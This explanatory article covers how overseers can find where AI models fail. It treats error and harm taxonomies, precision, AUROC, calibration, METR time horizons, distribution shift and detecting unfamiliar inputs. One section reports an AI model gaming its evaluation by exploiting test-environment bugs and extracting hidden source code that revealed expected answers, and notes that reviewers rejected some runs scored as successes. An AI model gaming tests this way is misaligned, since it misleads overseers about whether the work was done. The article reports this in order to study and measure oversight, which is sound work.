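# Finding where an AI model is likely to fail, and the signs by which people can notice

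## What average accuracy does not tell an overseer

An AI model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are right. Developers usually report it as a single figure for a whole test set, and buyers use it to compare models. A model with a high average can still be wrong often on particular kinds of input, and the average does not show which kinds. It is also little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular output.

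Suppose an insurer uses a language model to summarise 10,000 claims. Customers typed 9,000 of them and wrote the other 1,000 by hand. The model summarises 2% of the typed claims (180) and 12% of the handwritten ones (120) incorrectly. Its average error rate is 3%, or 300 wrong summaries.

The 3% error rate is correct, and a manager can multiply it by next month's volume to budget for corrections, or compare it with a rival product's rate. But the insurer would get the same 3% whether the model erred equally often on typed and handwritten claims, or got every typed claim right and 300 of the 1,000 handwritten ones wrong. A sensible claims handler would work quite differently in these two cases, and she cannot tell from the average which one she is in.

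Average accuracy does not show where errors concentrate or which observable signs mark a particular summary as likely to be wrong. The insurer can study the first question before it puts the system to use, by measuring accuracy separately on typed and handwritten claims (each such subgroup is a slice of the data). It would find that handwriting is a weak region, meaning a part of the range of inputs where the model errs clearly more often than its average. The second question arises only once a summary exists, and knowing the weak region does not answer it. The model summarizes 880 of the handwritten claims correctly, and 180 of the 300 errors are among the typed claims, where a handler who had learned to distrust handwriting would not be looking.

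### Error, failure and harm

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish errors from failures, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Their standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do, and a fault is the cause of an error.

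Suppose the model is poor at telling a handwritten 7 from a 1. That weakness is a fault, but it has no effect on claims without an ambiguous 7. Then a claim for £7,200 arrives, and the model's summary gives £1,200, which is an error. If the handler checks the summary against the original and corrects it, the error has no further effect. If she does not, and the insurer pays £1,200, the service has failed. The harm is that the customer is £6,000 short and cannot repair her roof.

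This description treats the handler as part of the system. If the system were only the model, the wrong summary would already be a failure, because summaries are all that the model delivers. Machine learning researchers often define the system that way and use "failure" for any wrong output. For oversight, the wider definition is more useful because it separates errors that somebody catches from failures. An error is therefore a wrong output, and a failure occurs when a wrong output gets past any checks and somebody acts on it. Harm is damage to a person, to property or to some other interest.

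Errors, failures and harms do not always occur together. An error in a claim summary does no harm if the handler catches it in time. A failure can also be harmless, as when the summary misstates the amount but the policy excludes that kind of damage, so the insurer would have paid nothing anyway. Harm can also follow from an output with no error in it, for example if an employee passes an accurate summary of a medical claim to the customer's boss. techUK, a trade body for British technology firms, reports a draft definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, of an AI incident as an event where the "development, use or malfunction" of a system leads to harm, so malfunction is only one of the causes it covers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that AI systems helped to carry out, and better accuracy would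 hardly have protected the victims.

A summary may follow its instructions exactly but omit the date of the damage because the instructions didn't ask for it. The handler who relies on it may then pay a claim on an expired policy. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure, because a service can fail when its specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for. "Wrong" therefore has to mean wrong for the purpose. A check that compares the output only with the instructions will always pass this summary.

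The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The misread seven that a handler corrects is not an incident, but it is good evidence of a hazard. An office that records only the payments that went wrong loses that evidence.

### The overseer and the sign

An overseer is a person whose task includes noticing and stopping wrong outputs, whatever their job title. The claims handler is an overseer, but the customer who spots the mistake in the insurer's letter is not, even if she is the first to see it, because nobody gave her that task and the service has already failed by then.

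The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower sense of overseer, meaning someone whom an organisation has assigned to oversee a system that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the system's design must enable this person to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. It must also enable them to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system. Understanding limitations and detecting anomalies correspond fairly closely to the two questions that the average leaves open. The power to reverse an output is easier to overlook, but a handler who recognises a wrong summary cannot stop the payment without the authority to hold it.

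A sign is anything an overseer can observe about an output, its production or its context that changes the probability that the output is wrong. Formally, S is a sign if P(wrong | S), the probability of a wrong output given S, differs from P(wrong). A total that does not match the items listed above it is a sign in the output. If the model summarises the same claim twice and gives different amounts, that is a sign in the production. Handwriting is a sign in the context because it raises the probability of a wrong summary from 3% to 12%. Typing is also a sign, and a mildly reassuring one, because it lowers the probability to 2%. Fluency is not a sign if 3% of the fluent summaries are wrong, the same rate as in the whole batch, even though fluent prose may sway a reader a good deal.

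A sign does not prove that a summary is wrong. The handler has to read the original claim to establish that, and she wants signs because she cannot read 10,000 claims.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose the insurer adds a small program that compares the amount in each summary with the amount the customer entered on a cover form, and flags any summary where the two differ. It flags 210 of the 300 wrong summaries. It also flags 485 of the 9,700 correct ones, because customers make mistakes on cover forms too.

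The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a sign or person flags, here 210 out of 300, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs flagged by mistake, in this case 485 out of 9,700, or 5%. Neither rate means much without the other. A program that flagged every summary would have a hit rate of 100%, but it would be worthless because its false-alarm rate would also be 100%.

Both rates measure how often the program flags an output, given whether that output is right or wrong. A handler who sees a flag wants to know whether the summary is wrong. Precision measures how likely that is, as the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. The program raised 695 flags and 210 were justified, so its precision is 30%. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, but in this office the first is 5% and the second is 70%.

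The gap comes from the base rate, which is the share of wrong outputs among all outputs before anyone looks at a sign. Here it is 3%. Right summaries outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one, so a small fraction of the right ones is still a larger pile than most of the wrong ones. The general formula is

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

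and with the insurer's figures it gives 0.021 ÷ (0.021 + 0.0485), or 0.30. Nothing about the program has to change for its precision to change. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same for typed and handwritten claims, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Typed | Handwritten | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong (base rate) | 180 (2%) | 120 (12%) | 300 (3%) |
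| Wrong and flagged | 126 | 84 | 210 |
| Right and flagged | 441 | 44 | 485 |
| Precision | 22% | 66% | 30% |

A flag is correct about two times in three on handwritten claims but about two times in nine on typed ones, so a handler who works only on typed claims may well conclude that the program is broken.

### AUROC

Many signs come in degrees. A model can attach a probability to each answer, for instance, and someone then has to choose the threshold at which an answer counts as suspect. A threshold that flags more answers catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

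More simply, the area (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output is ranked as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a paper on predicting which programming tasks AI systems will complete, explains it this way for failing and successful attempts. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Ties count as one half, a convention that *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) states for medical images.

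The AUROC for handwriting comes from comparing each of the 300 wrong summaries with each of the 9,700 right ones, which makes 2,910,000 pairs. In 1,058,400 pairs, the wrong summary comes from a handwritten claim and the right one from a typed claim, so handwriting ranks the pair correctly. In 158,400, the reverse is true. The remaining 1,693,200 pairs are ties, with both claims typed or both handwritten, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore (1,058,400 + 846,600) ÷ 2,910,000, or about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.825 for the cover-form flag.

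If an overseer uses the average accuracy as the score instead, every claim gets the same prediction, a 97% chance of being right. All 2,910,000 pairs are then ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A model with 60% or 99.9% accuracy would give the same result, because a constant score cannot rank one case above another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That average gives no informed estimate of success on any one problem from the set, even when one problem is known to be very easy and another very hard.

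*Agent psychometrics* points out that AUROC needs no fixed threshold and is robust when one class is much larger than the other. That robustness can mislead an overseer. Because AUROC ignores the base rate, a high value does not guarantee high precision. The cover-form flag, for example, has an AUROC of 0.825, yet most of its alarms are false.

Handwriting has an AUROC of 0.65 over the whole batch but only 0.5 within the handwritten pile or the typed pile, because every claim in a pile has the same score. It separates hard claims from easy ones but doesn't show which hard claim went wrong. The cover-form flag still has an AUROC of 0.825 within each pile. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) raises the same problem as handwriting for programs that predict when an AI coding system will fail, because a score can reach a high AUROC without picking up anything about the particular attempt.

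### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every stated probability leaves it unchanged. Some decisions also depend on the values themselves. A handler who reads "90%" will want to know whether nine in ten such summaries are right. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them.

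The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, one sorts the predictions into bins of equal width by their stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

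Suppose the claims model states 99% confidence for 8,000 summaries and gets 98% of them right, and states 85% confidence for the other 2,000 and gets 93% right, again making 300 errors in total. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, with gaps of 1 and 8 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.024. With five bins, both groups fall into the bin from 80% to 100%, where the average confidence is 96.2% and the accuracy is 97%. The overconfidence in one group partly cancels the underconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops to 0.008, even though the model's outputs are the same. Pavlovic lists this sensitivity to the choice of bins among the most common complaints about the measure, and an ECE reported without its bins is hard to interpret.

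A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's confidence scores help find its errors. If all 10,000 claims are given the average accuracy, 97%, as their confidence, they fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is 0. Pavlovic gives the same case with ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated by this measure, though it has learned nothing about pictures. The claims model's own confidence has a worse ECE but an AUROC of about 0.64, so it is more useful than the constant 97% to a handler deciding which claims to read first. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how well one can predict a language model's successes, uses a scoring rule that gives a constant prediction of average accuracy a score of zero, which seems right.

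Zhou and colleagues note that average accuracy is calibrated only on data like the data that produced it. The model's 97% average combines 98% accuracy on typed claims with 88% on handwritten ones. If a flood cuts off the internet in one region and half of the next 10,000 claims are handwritten, the insurer should expect 100 errors among the typed claims and 600 among the handwritten ones. The error rate would be 7% instead of the 3% implied by the average, although the model is no worse at either kind of claim than before.

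## How a model's reliability varies across tasks, repeated runs and task length

Splitting the insurer's claims into typed and handwritten ones gives two accuracies instead of one. A complete description would give the chance of a correct summary for each claim. A model's performance distribution is how its chance of being right varies across inputs, across repeated runs on the same input, and over time. Time here means both the months a model is in use, during which its inputs may change, and the length of a single task.

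Let p(x) be the chance that a model gets input x right on one run. Average accuracy is the mean of p(x), and very different distributions can have the same mean. Suppose two models each average 50% on 100 tasks. Model A solves 50 of the tasks on every run and never solves the other 50, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run. An overseer who learns which tasks A can do can use it only for those and get no wrong outputs. She can't do this with B, because it is equally reliable on every task, but she can run it again and hope for a better result.

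The variance of the outcomes separates the two cases. If a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the average accuracy is μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ), and it divides into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p(x) across inputs + average of p(x)(1 − p(x))

The total is 0.25 for both models. All of it comes from differences between inputs for A, and from differences between runs for B.

Models with the same average success rate can also differ in how task length affects them. If half of the 100 tasks take a person one hour and half take eight, a model that solves half of each group averages 50%, and so does one that solves 90% of the one-hour tasks and 10% of the eight-hour ones. Length is strictly a feature of the input, like handwriting, but an overseer can often estimate it before the work starts.

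### Known points and the gaps between them

People call a model jagged when it does well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) showed how random gaps in what a model knows could alone cause this unevenness. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and gives each task a number as its correct answer. He assumes that the correct answer follows a Brownian motion along the line, so the difference between the answers to two tasks is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the distance between them.

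The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random with an average density of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process). For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value. Under these assumptions no better guess exists. If the nearest known points are at a and b, the expected squared error on a task at x is

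σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest midway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of 2 units and at 2 in a gap of 8. A task one unit inside the longer gap has an error of 0.875, more than any task in the shorter gap. The average error across a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge on which spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she is willing to cross only when the average is 6 metres or less, she would cross if she relied on the engineer's figure but not if she used her own. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A task drawn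 at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps take up more of the line.

The effect grows as the gaps become more unequal. The experienced average is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV². CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the bridge, the factor is 1.36. When known points fall at random with density λ, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the factor is 2. The average gap is then 1/λ long, but the gap containing a task averages 2/λ. The task's expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice the error expected in a gap of average length.

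In this model, a larger or better-trained AI has more known points. Extra points can only narrow the gap around a task, so they never raise its expected error. The errors shrink, but they remain as uneven relative to one another as before. Doubling the number of pylons turns the spans into 1 and 4 metres and halves the experienced average to 3.4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the factor is still 1.36. For points scattered at random, the factor stays at 2 however dense they become.

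That unevenness may not matter to someone with a fixed tolerance. With denser knowledge, the walker who accepted 6 metres can now cross even the longest span. Her problem returns if the improved bridge leads her to carry heavier loads. Gans represents the user's tolerance with q, the squared error at which an answer is worth no more to her than doing without the AI. High stakes mean a low q. If λ doubles and q halves, the two changes cancel out for the user.

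A user who doesn't know the AI's expected error on each task should rely on it for everything if q is at least 1/(3λ), and otherwise for nothing. When q equals 1/(3λ), she gains nothing on average. A user who does know the expected error on each task can limit her reliance to tasks where it is below q. For the same q, Gans's formula gives her an average gain of about 0.34, where a perfectly accurate answer is worth 1. Both users have the same AI, so the whole gain comes from knowing where it is weak.

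These results assume that tasks lie on a line, while real tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans points out that in more dimensions the known points divide the space into cells, and random tasks still fall disproportionately in the large ones. But how a cell's size relates to the error inside it depends on how answers vary across the space, so the doubling and the one sixth hold only for the line.

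The assumption of random coverage is harder to accept. A model trained mostly on typed text has a systematic gap at handwriting, and Gans acknowledges that uneven density would leave hard regions in even a very large model. Users also don't draw their tasks evenly from all possible ones. If 90% of the walker's steps fell on the 2-metre spans, her average would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. People may well ask most often about subjects that have been written about a great deal. Users may therefore meet more or fewer errors than a benchmark suggests, depending on which tasks they bring.

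Optimal interpolation is the least realistic assumption in Gans's model, because it means that all error comes from missing knowledge. A language model can answer a question correctly and then fail when somebody rewords it. An improved model also doesn't always keep all the points that the old one had. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on models that lost earlier abilities as developers updated them in sequence. The AI in Gans's model also gives the same answer every time it is given the same task, but language models often don't. Gans does not fit his model to data, though he cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and hurt their work on others that looked similar.

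### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one input can lead to different outputs. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps with the help of tools, resolves a certain kind of complaint correctly with probability p on each independent run. Over k runs,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

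If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of five independent runs, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance of succeeding every time. For k runs, researchers usually write the at-least-once figure as pass@k and the every-time figure as pass^k. The at-least-once figure is useful when a dependable check can pick out a successful run, as a thorough set of tests can for a computer program. A company that lets the agent answer customers unattended needs the every-time figure.

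Average accuracy across a set of tasks is not enough to calculate the share solved at least once or the share solved every time. Over six runs, model A from the earlier example solves 50% of its tasks at least once and the same 50% every time. Model B solves 98% at least once but fewer than 2% every time.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, gives results for an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore solved about two thirds of the tasks at least once, but an overseer would be wrong to treat each task as a coin toss, because most had the same outcome every time.

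METR now runs an agent six times on each task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of passing all six runs, so the group of tasks that the agent solved every time probably includes some that it would fail with more runs.

Runs can also differ in how badly they fail. Margondai and colleagues report that in Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which a model manages a simple business over a long period, every model tested got stuck in loops in some runs and never recovered. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and these failures were not clearly related to how much text the model could hold in its working context.

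### How far success falls as tasks get longer

The every-time formula also applies within a single task if every step has to succeed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's work, gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. Over twenty steps, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.95^20, or 36%. Agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, so the calculation underestimates their chance of success on many tasks, but it explains why task length is worth measuring.

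*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR uses to measure how reliability changes with task length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both describe how long the work takes a person, and the agent is often several times faster.

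Metavert copied these values from METR's data file on October 6, 2026. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals in the same unit as the figure before them, and the last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
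| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Opus might therefore suit someone who wants an occasional success on a hard problem, and Gemini someone who wants few failures on shorter work. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking could be due to the choice of tasks, but the table still shows that a single horizon is not enough to choose between models.

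Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's earlier data fit a model of exponential decay, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. They put the 80% horizon in this model at roughly a quarter of the 50% one, although the formula gives a 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% one (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). All six ratios in the table are higher. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. If an agent always fails at some short tasks and always succeeds at some long ones, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and the two horizons are far apart.

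The critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliable performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that "there is plenty of headroom left" on METR's tasks if one demands 80% or 95% success. METR publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. It says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the success rate fell exponentially with task length, the 99% horizon would be 69 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 15 minutes for Mythos Preview. The model's measured 80% horizon is shorter than exponential decay predicts, so its 99% horizon is probably under 15 minutes.

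METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, because too few of them are long enough. METR's David Rein wrote of the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for an early GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

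The 80% horizon can change even when the 50% horizon hardly does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the older suite. With the new suite and a later correction to METR's calculations, the 50% horizon is almost the same, but the 80% horizon is 49 minutes. The ratio of 10.3 between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 might be just as sensitive to such changes.

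### When cheating counts as success

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

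METR's standard rule is to mark such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The standard rule makes sense for an overseer, because a program that passes its tests by copying the answers doesn't do the job it was written for. But the rule may understate what the model can do, because a run in which the model cheated is poor evidence of whether it could have succeeded honestly. The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert, METR reported in its May 2026 risk report that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

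### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. METR says agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged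 none of them useful.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

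Part of the gap between 16 minutes and Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours may come from how human working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, 16 minutes of the expert's work would be 160 minutes on METR's scale. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than the early Mythos Preview, so the difference in measurement probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

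OpenAI's success rates vary even more with the kind of work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% that involved launching it, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of that spread may reflect length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But length probably doesn't explain the whole 54-point gap, because the success rate is only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones.

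## Gaps in the data and changes in the data

A model often has a weak region because its training data, the examples it learned from, included few inputs of that kind. Developers measure the model's accuracy on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. They often create the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so both have the same gaps. If customers send handwritten claims but the collection contained none, the model won't have learned to read them, and the test won't have revealed the weakness.

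A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Such shifts are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared samples of the prompts people give language models and found significant differences between periods, groups of users and regions. A shift is not always harmful. For example, the average accuracy of the insurer's model would rise if customers stopped writing by hand.

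### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Suppose the insurer also has a model that marks each claim as fraudulent or genuine. In an input shift, which researchers call covariate shift, the mix of claims changes, but the correct answer for any given claim does not. The flood that drove customers to pen and paper caused this kind of shift. In an outcome shift, or label shift, the share of claims that are fraudulent changes, while frauds and genuine claims each look the way they did before. A recession might cause an outcome shift by tripling the number of frauds.

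The relation between input and correct answer can also change, which researchers often call concept drift. Suppose a garage that always sent honest invoices gets a new owner, who bills for repairs that nobody made. The invoices look the same as before, but the correct answer is now "fraudulent".

An insurer that has the new claims but doesn't know which are fraudulent may be unable to tell which shift has occurred. Suppose its fraud model marks every claim with a cash receipt as fraudulent. Investigators checked 1,000 of last year's claims and found the following.

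| | Fraudulent | Genuine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash receipt | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No cash receipt | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model was wrong about 180 genuine claims and 20 fraudulent ones out of 1,000, an error rate of 20%. This month 38% of claims come with a cash receipt, up from 26%. If only the inputs have shifted, 180 in every 260 cash claims are still genuine and 20 in every 740 other claims are still fraudulent, so the error rate is 0.38 × 180/260 + 0.62 × 20/740, or 28%. If only the outcomes have shifted, 80% of fraudulent claims and 20% of genuine ones still come with a cash receipt. Fraud must then have risen to 30% of claims to account for the 38%, but the error rate is still 20%, because the model is right about 80% of fraudulent claims and 80% of genuine ones.

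*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that any method that gives the correct error rate under one of these shifts gives a wrong one under the other. The paper's definition of an input shift also requires every new input to be of a kind that occurred before. The insurer can predict its error rate after the flood by reweighting the rates for typed and handwritten claims, but if it has never had a claim in Welsh, it has no rate for such claims to reweight.

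Some shifts involve facts that the text leaves out. For example, fraud may be more common in one town, but the claim form doesn't ask for the town. If many new customers come from there, the same wording becomes more likely to be fraudulent. From the text alone, this change in customers looks like a change in the relation between wording and fraud. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that established methods for language models miss the part of a shift caused by such missing facts, and that this part can distort the models' evaluation.

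### Why thin coverage causes errors

A model can handle a case without having seen examples of it if the case follows a pattern the model learned elsewhere, as most spelling does. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model (one with only its initial training on text) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

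The bound uses the number of facts that appear only once to estimate how many don't appear at all. Similarly, if many species in a naturalist's notebook have a single entry, the forest probably holds many more that she hasn't seen. Later training can teach a model to decline questions about missing facts, which prevents errors but doesn't supply the facts.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models recalled a fact better the more often it occurred in the training data. For OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between how often two names occur together and the model's accuracy on questions linking them. There were exceptions, such as constellations, which the model named correctly for 84% of stars even though a star and its constellation appeared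 together only about 21 times on average.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same upward trend in individual languages. It appeared early in training and grew stronger. But no fixed number of repetitions guarantees that a model will retain a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly after more data, so the paper measures recall as a function of the number of encounters with a fact instead of looking for a threshold. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model every 20,000 training steps and found that it kept learning some facts and forgetting others. The model did better on frequent facts, but frequency alone did not explain the pattern, and when a fact first appeared in training may also have mattered.

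These results are correlations, and the models are small by current standards. The *LMEnt* model has one billion parameters and OLMo-7B has seven billion. A leading model can probably recall many of the facts they missed, and one that can search the web may not need to recall them. An overseer can more safely rely on the direction of the effect than on the numbers.

The studies count facts, but formats can be rare too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that unfamiliar vocabulary, styles or structures can lead a language model to misread a text. Large models handle moderate changes, but their performance can drop sharply with a new language or highly specialised jargon. A surveyor's report full of abbreviations may be harder for the insurer's model than a clumsy letter from a customer.

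### When the developer keeps the training data secret

The insurer can't see the training data, so it can't count how often a garage's name or a type of form occurs there. As a proxy, it can check how often Wikipedia mentions a subject or how many people view the subject's page, which gives a rough idea of how much the web contains about it. It can also ask the developer when the training data end and which languages they cover, which is a smaller request than asking for the data.

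A proxy doesn't show what the developer filtered out or repeated, so the insurer should use it mainly to decide what to test. It might write 200 pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a well-known car or an obscure one, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. If the model does much worse on the obscure cars, the insurer has found a weak region, and it doesn't need to know whether the training data caused it. The insurer should also keep a set of its own claims with checked answers. These can stand in for the training data in most of the methods below, because the insurer needs to know whether a new claim differs from those on which it has measured the model.

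### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise inputs unlike the known data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a simple method for images:

1. Embed the input, which means running it through a neural network and keeping the list of numbers from the second-to-last layer. Scale the list so that its length as a vector is 1.
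2. Do the same for all the known examples, and measure the distance from the new input to each of them.
3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score. They used k = 50 in one experiment.
4. Set a threshold that 95% of known inputs pass, and flag anything farther away.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of strange inputs. Suppose 95% of the insurer's known claims have their fiftieth-nearest neighbour within a distance of 0.40. With the threshold at 0.40, a new claim whose fiftieth-nearest neighbour is 0.62 away gets a flag.

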